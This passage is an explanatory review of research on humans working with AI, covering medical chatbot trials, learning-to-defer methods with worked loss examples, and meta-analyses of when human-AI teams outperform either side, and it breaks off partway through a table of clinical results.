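In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) want more interactive tests, but they also defend fixed questions because the results are easy to compare and repeat. They argue that interactive tests should supplement fixed ones where interaction is part of the ability being measured. Translating a given sentence or classifying a given image usually requires no further input from a user. A program that looks for aneurysms receives the whole scan, so its score does not depend on how well someone describes the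 image, although what a radiologist does with the output still matters.

Model scores also give some information about joint results. A correlation of 0.45 is weak but positive, and GPT-4o remained ahead of Llama when people used them. In the medical study, all three models named a relevant condition at least 90% of the time, so their scores differed too little to predict much about which would help people most. A comparison that included a much weaker model might have found a clearer relationship.

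Better models can also make people more productive. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks to complete with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress reduced the time people took by 8%. The gains were larger for analytical tasks than for tasks that required the AI to use tools over several steps. This is good evidence that improving models helps their users on average, though we can't tell from a model's score how much it will help with a particular task.

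Defenders of model scores can also argue that better models will depend less on their users. If a patient had not said where the pain was, a capable enough chatbot could ask, and then explain clearly which of the possible illnesses was most urgent. The gap between a model's own results and its users' results would then shrink as models improved.

### What changed with newer models

Both experiments used models from 2024, which are now old. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the medical study's researchers responds to this objection by citing studies of newer chatbots that suggest the same problems remain. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 found more mixed results.

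The most encouraging evidence concerns what users leave out. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to five versions of a Google chatbot in the Fitbit app, each with different instructions. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, either by following the questions doctors learn to ask or by choosing their own. Each version listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the first five included the diagnosis the participant had received from a health care provider.

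The four versions that drew out more information were 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. Those that chose their own questions scored 72%, and those that followed the standard questions scored 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement came from changing how the chatbot conducted the conversation, not from giving it more medical knowledge, so a benchmark that supplies the whole case at the start could not have detected it.

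However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list rather than what participants concluded from it. In the earlier medical study, the larger loss came after the chatbot made its suggestions, and this experiment can't show whether better interviewing reduces that loss. The accuracy figures also come only from the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis, fewer than one in ten of all participants.

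It may help to have someone with medical training judge the suggestions. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), another Google chatbot interviewed patients before urgent care appointments and listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician. The list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but the study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the chatbot improved patients' diagnoses. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* included a comparison group. In this trial with 68 students, those who used a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who did not. Medical students know more than the general public about which suggestions are plausible, which may explain their large gain, though the cases and scoring also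 differed.

Studies of beginners in biology suggest that newer models can also help people without such training. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners difficult questions and access to several leading models from 2025. These beginners were several times more accurate than those who had only the internet. In the medical study, by contrast, chatbot users had done no better than the control group. But the models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so users again failed to get the most out of the models.

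The benefit was smaller when beginners had to do practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where access to language models helped beginners get further but did not increase the share who finished. The study suggests that benchmarks may overstate a model's value to beginners because experts write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask next or recognise that an answer is incomplete.

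None of these studies repeats the medical experiment with a 2026 model and measures what ordinary people conclude. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration* comes closer in design. The trial, registered as completed in July 2025, compares a chatbot with an internet search and has 6,360 participants. A newer trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is recruiting participants to compare a standard chatbot with one designed to address both incomplete descriptions of symptoms and misread advice. If the redesigned chatbot helps people make better decisions, that will be evidence that developers can recover some of the lost accuracy by changing how a model communicates.

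## Should a model be trained for its own accuracy or for the team's?

Developers can try to improve joint results by changing how people use a model or what the model is trained to do. Training adjusts a model to minimise one number, the loss. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, observe that ordinary models are trained for the machine's own performance, whereas hybrid systems are designed to do well on the whole task. When a person can take some of the cases, the model that performs best alone may not be the one that gives the best joint results.

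### The two losses

In its simplest form, the ordinary loss is the share of cases that the model gets wrong:

L(h) = (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here n is the number of training cases, and Σ adds up one term per case. For case i, xᵢ is the model's input, such as a scan, h(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and yᵢ is the correct answer. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so every mistake adds 1 to the sum.

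The deferral loss is for a system that can hand a case to a person instead of deciding it. This version follows Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*:

L(h, r) = (1/n) Σ { (1 − r(xᵢ)) · 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] + r(xᵢ) · (1[mᵢ ≠ yᵢ] + c) }

The handover rule, r(xᵢ), equals 1 if the system hands case i to the person and 0 if the model decides it. The person's answer is mᵢ. The person's time on one case counts as c mistakes, so if c = 0.1, the time spent on ten handovers counts as much as one mistake. When the model decides, only the first term counts, which is the model's error. When the person decides, only the second term counts, which is the person's error plus c, so the model's own answer to that case makes no difference.

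Suppose 60 of 100 cases are type 1 and 40 are type 2. The person is right on 60% of type 1 and 90% of type 2. Model A is right on 85% of both types, while model B is right on 95% of type 1 and 50% of type 2.

| Correct answers | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (60 cases) | 36 | 51 | 57 |
| Type 2 (40 cases) | 36 | 34 | 20 |
| All cases, working alone | 72 | 85 | 77 |
| All cases, with type 2 handed to the person | – | 87 | 93 |

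The ordinary loss is 0.15 for A and 0.23 for B, so ordinary training would select A. With no penalty for using the person's time, the deferral loss is 0.13 for A's team and 0.07 for B's, so training for the team would select B. B's weakness on type 2 doesn't raise the team's loss because the person handles all of those cases.

The answer changes if the person's time is valuable enough. If each handover adds a loss of c, where a mistake is a loss of 1, handing over 40 of the 100 cases brings the loss for B's team to 0.07 + 0.4c. This is lower than A's 0.15 only if c is below 0.2. If c is higher, the best choice is to let A decide every case. Someone therefore has to decide how much a mistake matters compared with a person's time before training a model for the team.

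The two aims conflict here only because neither model is good at everything. A third model that was right on 95% of type 1 and 85% of type 2 would be the most accurate of the three alone and would match B in the team. Mozannar and Sontag prove more generally that if nothing limits what the model can learn, the classifier that minimises the ordinary loss also minimises the deferral loss, and only the handover rule has to account for the person. The argument for training the model differently therefore depends on it having too little capacity or data to do well on every case.

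### Learning to defer

Systems that decline to answer when they are unsure are much older than the deferral loss. The usual method, rejection learning, adds a fixed penalty for each case the model passes on, regardless of who receives it. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel replaced the fixed penalty with the error of the person who takes the case, and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

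They tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and health insurance patients, simulating the person with a second model that had some information the first one lacked. In one test, they made the simulated person unreliable by reversing 30% of its answers about younger defendants or male patients. The simulated person was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best deferring systems beat both. These systems handed over more cases from the groups that the simulated person judged well and fewer from the others. Rejection learning could not do this because it had no information about the person.

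Ideally, the system should hand over a case if the chance that the person is right, minus c, is higher than the chance that the model's best answer is right. To learn this rule, Mozannar and Sontag treat "hand over" as one more category that the model can choose. They train with a substitute for the deferral loss because a small adjustment to a model usually changes none of its answers, which leaves the deferral loss unchanged and unable to guide training. When the person's time is not counted (c = 0), the substitute is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, plus −ln p(hand over) if the person was right.

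Suppose a scan has a 70% chance of showing an aneurysm, and a radiologist would be right about it 90% of the time. The substitute loss is lowest when the model outputs 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 for "aneurysm", 0.3/1.9 = 0.16 for "no aneurysm" and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for "hand over". Because "hand over" has the highest output, the model passes the scan to the radiologist.

A simpler method is to train the model in the ordinary way, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and give each case to the person or the first model, whichever seems more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag compared this method with joint training on small photographs in ten categories. Their simulated person knew some categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. Joint training was about one percentage point more accurate on average, but its advantage was much larger when data were scarce. With 2,000 training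 images and a person who knew five categories, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the simpler method.

They also simulated a person by drawing on the answers that real annotators had given to the same kind of photographs. This person alone was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3%, and the simpler one 95.1%. However, the training did not count the person's time, and the jointly trained system handed over about 48% of the images, compared with only about 21% for the simpler one. That is roughly 23 extra handovers for each extra correct answer. At these handover rates, joint training was better only if preventing one mistake was worth more than that many handovers.

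Better accuracy for the team also does not guarantee fairer decisions. In a test on hate speech detection, the rate at which a classifier wrongly flagged tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The simulated person had a gap of 3 points. When the simpler method divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 45 points, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. A developer who cares about this gap has to measure it for the whole system.

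### Learning to complement people

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) used people's recorded answers to test when joint training helps most. In the systems it studied, a rule determines from each case whether to consult a person. Some versions then adopt the person's answer, while others combine it with the model's own information. The researchers compared models trained together with this rule to models trained alone, with the rule added afterwards. The score was the classification error plus a penalty for consulting people.

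One task was to classify galaxies for Galaxy Zoo. Among models that estimated the value of asking, joint training reduced the score (lower is better) by an average of 39% for the simplest and about 9% for those with a second layer. The reduction for the simplest models ranged from 22% to 73%, depending on the cost of asking. On the other task, finding breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, joint training helped some simple models by up to 20%, but deeper ones improved by only about 2% or not at all. This fits the theory, since the choice of which part of a task to learn matters less when a model can learn nearly all of it. Joint training helped more when the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm.

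The cancer results show the worked example's trade-off in real data. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. A model trained in isolation was wrong on 29% of that group. The jointly trained model got all of it right, but made more mistakes in another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. The net gain was only 2%, and with 127 slides in total, some of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

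These results suggest that training for the team matters most when the model is small, data is scarce, or some errors are much worse than others. They give less reason to expect large gains from retraining a model that is already strong across the whole task, although it can still be worth training the system to decide which cases to hand to a person.

### The most accurate model as an adviser

In the methods described so far, the system decides who takes each case. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), the person instead chooses whether to accept the model's recommendation or solve the case without it. A correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake loses β points, and solving the case subtracts λ points for effort. If the person solves cases correctly with probability a, the best policy is to accept whenever the model's confidence is at least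 a − λ/(1 + β).

In the main experiments, a correct answer earned one point, a mistake lost one point (β = 1), and the person lost half a point for the effort of solving a case (λ = 0.5). The person never made a mistake (a = 1), so solving a case earned 0.5 points overall, and accepting the model's recommendation was worthwhile only if the model's confidence was at least 75%. Raising that confidence from 55% to 70% would not improve the team's score, because the person would solve the case either way. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise the team's expected score, even if the models became less accurate on cases that the person would solve anyway.

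They measured the payoff in two ways. The expected payoff gives credit according to the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, while the actual payoff counts only whether each final decision was right and what it cost. The table shows linear models on four real data sets, before and after training for the team.

| Prediction task | Model's accuracy | Expected payoff | Actual payoff |
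|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment (German data) | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Credit risk (FICO data) | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Death in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

The expected payoff rose on three of the four tasks, but the actual payoff fell on all four, and it fell on all four with small neural networks too. The two measures can diverge partly because a correct recommendation has a higher expected payoff at 99% confidence than at 80%, although the person accepts it and is right in both cases. On the credit-risk data, the retrained model became uncertain about every case, so the person solved them all and the team's payoff was 0.5, the same as with no model and lower than the 0.575 with the original model.

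Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively through simple two-input models to check whether their training method had caused the mismatch, and the mismatch remained. When they searched for the highest actual payoff instead, the payoff on new cases rose by at most 0.007 on any of the four real data sets and fell slightly on two. The clearest improvement was on artificial data built to illustrate the idea, where the actual payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654 while the model's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points.

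The most accurate model isn't always the best teammate, but these experiments give little reason to expect a large improvement on real tasks from training a model for the team. The expected gains also tended to shrink as the penalty for mistakes grew, because the simulated user then accepted fewer recommendations. The experiments had no human participants and assumed that the user always followed the best policy and took the model's stated confidence at face value.

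*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports more encouraging results for designing for the team, from a preregistered online hiring game with real participants. The algorithm had each applicant's personality type, and the participant knew the role. Participants made better decisions with recommendations designed to complement what they knew than with recommendations based on the algorithm's best predictions. With the complementary recommendations, they also outperformed people alone and the algorithm alone. Designing for the team should help most when information is divided neatly between the person and the algorithm, as it was in this game.

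### Records that keep people's mistakes

Ordinary training requires only the correct answer to each case, but training with the deferral loss also requires a person's answer. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this makes the data expensive to collect. For chest X-rays, the correct answer might come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, and the human answer from a radiologist who had no part in that consensus.

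Developers need to record the correct answer and the human's answer separately. If one radiologist labels each scan and that label is used as both, the radiologist will appear never to make a mistake. With c = 0, a system trained on such data can't score better by deciding a case itself than by passing it to the radiologist.

Human-in-the-loop labelling projects can supply the data needed to train a model for the team if they keep each person's answers. Wilder and colleagues used the consensus of more than 30 Galaxy Zoo volunteers as the correct answer and a single volunteer's label as the human answer. For the cancer slides, they used the diagnosis of a pathologist with unlimited time as the correct answer and the diagnoses of a panel under realistic time pressure as the human answers. But many projects keep only the majority vote, which discards the evidence about where people go wrong.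 Storing each labeller's answer, along with when and under what conditions they gave it, would take little extra work.

Not every training example needs a human answer. In their test with real annotators, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 training images. They used these to train a model that predicted when a person would be wrong, then applied it to another 50,000 images. This worked slightly better than training on the larger set first and learning the handover rule afterwards (96.3% compared with 96.0%).

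Records of past decisions are harder to use than labels because they show only the outcome of the action someone took. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) extend their method to records in which people always took the same action in certain kinds of cases. If doctors operated on every patient with a certain condition, the records contain no direct evidence of how those patients would have done without surgery. Gao and colleagues also address future cases that differ from the recorded ones.

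### When the person's answers change

The deferral loss treats the person's answers as fixed, so it assumes people will judge a case the same way once the system is in use. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) notes that Wilder and colleagues tested their system on answers from people who did not know they were part of a human-AI team.

A handover rule can change people's answers by changing the mix of cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At a setting meant to hand over about 10% of all cases, the methods handed over 38% to 48% of the X-rays showing a collapsed lung. That may be sensible, since rare conditions are hard for a model to learn, but the radiologist would then see a very different mix of cases from that in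 the hospital's records.

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix of cases people receive affects their accuracy. They had 226 people each classify 150 galaxy images, all handed over by a deferral method, as smooth or not smooth. Some participants saw an even mix, while others saw mostly one type. Those with the uneven mix were less accurate on the type they saw most, whichever type it was. The researchers suspect that people expected more variety and began to doubt correct answers after repeating them many times, as students do in a multiple-choice exam when the answer keeps being "B". That explanation rests on exploratory analysis, and radiologists might react differently from people sorting galaxies. But the result contradicts the assumption that the handover rule has no effect on the person's accuracy.

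Handing over cases can also have good effects. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more capable and more satisfied working on cases a model had handed over than on random ones. A developer can see which effect is stronger by collecting new answers while the rule is in use. Telling people what mix of cases to expect might also help.

People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. A drop of this kind could reverse the choice of model in the worked example. If the person's accuracy on type 2 fell from 90% to 70%, B's team would get 85 cases right, the same as A alone, and any further fall would make the team worse than A.

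Mou and colleagues therefore let the handover rule use the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. Their systems consistently outperformed ordinary deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but all the people were simulated, some with patterns of decline taken from real annotators. In practice, the system learns whether the person was right only on the cases it handed over, and only after someone has checked the answer. If it stops handing over cases after the person has a bad hour, it gets no evidence that the person has recovered.

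### How hard it is to find the best rule

Even with perfect records, finding the best combination of model and handover rule can be very hard. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues studied linear models, which separate cases with a straight boundary. If some linear classifier makes no mistakes on its own, a computer can find one efficiently. But they prove that when the system can also hand over cases, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear classifier and linear handover rule that together do even slightly better than flipping a coin, even if some such pair would make no mistakes. The proof assumes that two classes of computational problem, NP and RP, are different, as most researchers believe.

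This result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out good solutions to ordinary problems. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues offer an exact method for data sets of moderate size and a faster approximate one. In one test on artificial data, the best possible pair had an error of 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2%, the approximate one 17.8%, and the best earlier method 21.4%. On real data, the approximate method was competitive with the best alternatives.

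De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, study a system that gives an expert a shortlist of answers from which the expert must choose. They prove that finding the shortlist that makes the expert most accurate is also computationally hard. In one of their examples, three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert never confuses the second and third answers with each other but often mistakes either for the first. With all three on the list, the expert is right 49% of the time. Removing the first answer raises this to 60%, but a method that considers only the model's probabilities would never remove it, because it is the most likely answer. In simulations, a simple method that builds the list one answer at a time came close to the best possible result.

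### Language models and several experts

Many organisations that use a language model cannot retrain it for their own team. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) notes that developers may train models on private data and release only the finished model. Its method therefore leaves the models fixed and learns only where to send each case. In the worked example, a clinic that could obtain only model A could raise its score from 85 to 87 by learning which cases to hand over, but it could not reach the 93 possible with model B.

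The "experts" in this work may be human specialists or larger, more expensive models. When the expert is a model, the cost c may be the price of running it instead of the value of a doctor's time. People can also get tired or begin to doubt a run of identical answers, and these difficulties don't arise with a larger model. Success at routing questions between language models is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work with people.

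Adding experts can make training harder. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* reports that a few experts are often favoured for most cases, which makes it harder to learn when to use the others. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that having several experts can also make the system's own classifier worse, because the system has to learn which expert to trust as well as how to do the task. Their remedy is to pick one reliable expert for each training case, which makes the problem much like deferring to a single person. Paat and Shen (2025) instead select a group of relevant human experts for each case.

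Human experts also have limited time, and a fixed c does not capture the effect of too many cases arriving at once. The tenth scan in a radiologist's queue delays more patients than the first. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues allow for a cap on the share of cases the system hands over, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that work with overloaded experts.

Even the best routing can only choose among the answers that the people and models would give separately. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a system of this kind cannot beat an imaginary selector that always picks the best available answer. Such a system can still achieve synergy as defined here, as B's team does. Even perfect deferral would not solve the cases that both sides get wrong, which make up what Hemmer and colleagues call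 the collaborative potential. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, distinguish deferral, in which only one side makes the final judgement, from systems that combine the person's and the AI's judgements of the same case.

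## Can people and AI together beat the better of the two?

In most joint systems researchers have tested, a person sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision. Sceptics argue that the result is usually worse than letting the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate, decide alone.

### The case for letting the stronger side decide

Suppose a hospital's AI reads 80% of scans correctly and its radiologists read 70% correctly. A radiologist who always follows the AI adds cost but no accuracy. One who sometimes overrules it but can't tell when it is wrong will replace more right answers than wrong ones. Sceptics conclude that hospitals should let the AI decide the kinds of cases it is better at, let people decide the rest, and rarely ask people to decide with AI advice.

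*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but information about the case that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as statistically independent of what they already knew.

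The second mistake amounts to counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow on the scan raises the chance to 50%. If the AI flags the scan because of the same shadow, the chance is still 50%. A radiologist who treated the flag as a separate finding of equal strength would raise her estimate to 90%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best design gives each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, later wrote an editorial with the physician Eric Topol that called for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists. RSNA publicised the editorial in July 2025.

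AI has since become much stronger at diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of the MAI-DxO system. The system and a group of generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Another study in *Science*, summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), found that OpenAI's much older o1 model also outperformed physicians, including on real emergency cases.

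Microsoft reported no results for physicians working with its AI, MAI-DxO. Its benchmark, introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), scores one diagnostician at a time, human or AI. A physician might have raised or lowered the AI's 83%. Hospitals usually send cases this hard to specialists, so the 36% probably understates what a hospital can do without AI. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish any effect on patients, and Microsoft plans a hospital study.

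People and AI also work jointly when each case goes to whichever is better at it, and this can achieve synergy, as in the deferral examples. The sceptics' doubt is whether a person who weighs the AI's advice before deciding will do better than the AI alone.

### The condition for synergy

Whether that person helps depends on the cases where she and the AI disagree. Campagner and colleagues derive the exact condition for yes-or-no questions. Suppose that whenever the two agree, their shared answer becomes the final one. Cases that both get right then stay right, and cases that both get wrong stay wrong. Each disagreement has one of four outcomes:

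- **s** – the person is right and keeps her answer, which saves the case from the AI's error
- **g** – the person is right but gives up her answer
- **k** – the AI is right and the person accepts its answer
- **l** – the AI is right but the person overrides it, which loses the case

If b is the number of cases that both get right, the three scores are:

together = b + s + k

AI alone = b + k + l

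human alone = b + s + g

Subtracting shows that the team beats the AI alone only if s > l, meaning the person corrects AI errors more often than she overrides correct AI answers. The team beats the person alone only if k > g, meaning she accepts corrections from the AI more often than she gives up correct answers of her own. Synergy requires both conditions, but if the AI is more accurate than the person, the first is enough, because a team that beats the AI then also beats the person.

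Suppose that out of 100 cases, a person and an AI are both right on 58, only the person is right on 12, only the AI is right on 22, and neither is right on 8. The person alone scores 70 and the AI alone scores 80. The table shows two people who fit these numbers but handle disagreements with the AI differently.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her answer when only she is right (12 cases) | 9 | 6 |
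| Overrides the AI when only it is right (22 cases) | 5 | 10 |
| Accepts the AI's answer when only it is right | 17 | 12 |
| Score together | 58 + 9 + 17 = 84 | 58 + 6 + 12 = 76 |
| Compared with the AI alone | +4 | −4 |
| Compared with the human alone | +14 | +6 |

Both people gain from the AI, but only the first achieves synergy. The AI is right in 22 of the 34 disagreements, so a person who overrode it at random would be right about 35% of the time. To improve on the AI, a person has to be right in more than half of their overrides. The first person is right in 9 of 14 overrides (64%) and the second in 6 of 16 (38%).

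Researchers usually describe the mistakes people make with advice as over-reliance, following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance, rejecting its advice when it is right. Someone who always copied the AI would repeat all its errors but still score 80, the same as the AI. Under the agreement rule, then, a team can score below the AI only if the person rejects correct advice. Over-reliance still does harm because the person corrects fewer of the AI's errors.

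Using advice well in most cases is not enough to beat the AI either. Suppose the person keeps 7 of the 12 answers that only she has right and accepts 12 of the 22 that only the AI has right. She handles most cases of both kinds correctly, but compared with the AI alone, the team gains 7 correct answers and loses 10, so it scores 77 instead of 80.

### Why confidence cannot settle every disagreement

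When a person and an AI disagree, following whichever is more confident can fail even if both are calibrated. Calibrated here means that when either puts the chance of a disease at 80%, the disease is present 80% of the time. The table gives an example with 100 patients.

| Patients | Person's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
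| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The person gives an estimate of 80% to 50 patients, of whom 40 have the disease, and 40% to the other 50, of whom 20 have it. These estimates are therefore calibrated, and so are the AI's. If each says "yes" above 50% and "no" below it, each is right about 70 patients. They disagree about 20 patients, none of whom has the disease. For each of these patients, one estimate is 80% and the other is 40%. The more confident side says "yes", since 80% is further from 50% than 40% is, so following that side gives the right answer for only 60 patients overall. Averaging the two estimates gives 60% for the same 20 patients, which is also a "yes", so it makes the same mistakes.

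Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the problem is general. They consider every fixed rule that turns calibrated estimates into a yes-or-no answer, and call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate side in any setting. This is a much lower standard than synergy, but the only rules that meet it always follow the same side, except when another side is completely certain.

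The exception applies to complete certainty, not to high confidence. An AI whose 95% estimates are right about 95% of the time overall can be right much less often in the cases where a doctor disagrees. A calibrated estimate of 100%, however, is always right, so no further information could change it. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one side decide and using the other only to catch obvious errors. People who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so a hospital would have to check how often this works.

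In the example, a better rule is to say "no" whenever the two disagree. This rule gives the right answer for 80 patients, which is synergy. But a hospital could discover it only from records that show both estimates and the outcome for the same patients. Peng and colleagues argue that a guarantee requires either such records or independent judgements, and that nobody can generally ensure that a person and an AI judge independently. Methods for learning to defer use such records.

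The theorem describes the worst possible setting, so it does not show that synergy is rare, and a simple rule may work well in a particular clinic. It also covers only rules that use just the two estimates, whereas a doctor may know why the AI is likely to be wrong about a given patient.

### What 106 experiments found

How often people manage this in practice is an empirical question. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, they converted each result to Hedges' g:

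g = c × (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and c is a correction factor for small samples, slightly below 1. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored about 2.3 points lower than the comparison.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
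| Together and the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together and the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation) but not better than the stronger of the two alone (synergy). The last two rows matter most for the sceptical argument. Working together usually improved the result when people were stronger than the AI and usually lowered it when the AI was stronger.

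The experiments with hotel reviews and photographs of birds had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. People were less accurate than the AI on the reviews and more accurate on the birds, and the combination beat the better of the two only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems studied, which may be another, simpler reason. Someone who keeps her own answers too often will score close to what she would score alone. That does little harm when she is better than the AI, but when the AI is better, it loses much of the AI's advantage.

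The results behind these averages varied widely, and about 85% of them came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. The average g for those tasks was −0.27. About 10% came from tasks such as writing or making images, where the average g was 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit joint systems because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI.

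Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect size (g) was 0.22, but this is weak evidence because it rests on only four results. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, and working together may help most on those tasks.

Neither explanations of the AI's answers nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference on average, though many designers have hoped they would help people judge its advice.

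### Did participants have a chance to learn?

In most of these studies, participants never saw the correct answers, and Berger and colleagues argue that the results therefore underestimate what people and AI can achieve together. The studies also typically had only one session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. A radiologist who has used the same software for two years may know that it mistakes old scars for tumours, but a participant who never learns whether the software was right can't discover such errors.

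They reanalysed the same 370 results according to whether participants received feedback giving the correct answer after each case. The average g for synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers.

| Experiments with AI explanations | Results | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
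| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing. Feedback lets people learn which explanations accompany good answers, so it makes sense that explanations and feedback would work better together. This could explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations, since most of the experiments that included explanations gave no feedback.

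The evidence on feedback is only correlational. None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues added other study features to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the association with feedback stayed the same, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. The estimate of 0.30 also comes from 24 results and is compatible with no synergy.

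Learning may also bring a team up to the AI's level but not beyond it. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants learned to follow a more accurate AI when they had useful signs of its accuracy. Following a more accurate AI more closely reduces under-reliance, but to outperform it, people must also learn to recognise its mistakes.

Feedback is harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. A doctor who clears a mammogram may not learn for two years that she missed a cancer, and may never hear about it if another clinic makes the diagnosis. A hospital could instead have its radiologists practise with the AI on old cases with known outcomes.

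### The "dominance trap" in clinical decisions

Campagner and colleagues applied their condition to seven sets of medical decisions. Clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The table gives accuracy and how often clinicians were right when they kept an answer that the AI disagreed with.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
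|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
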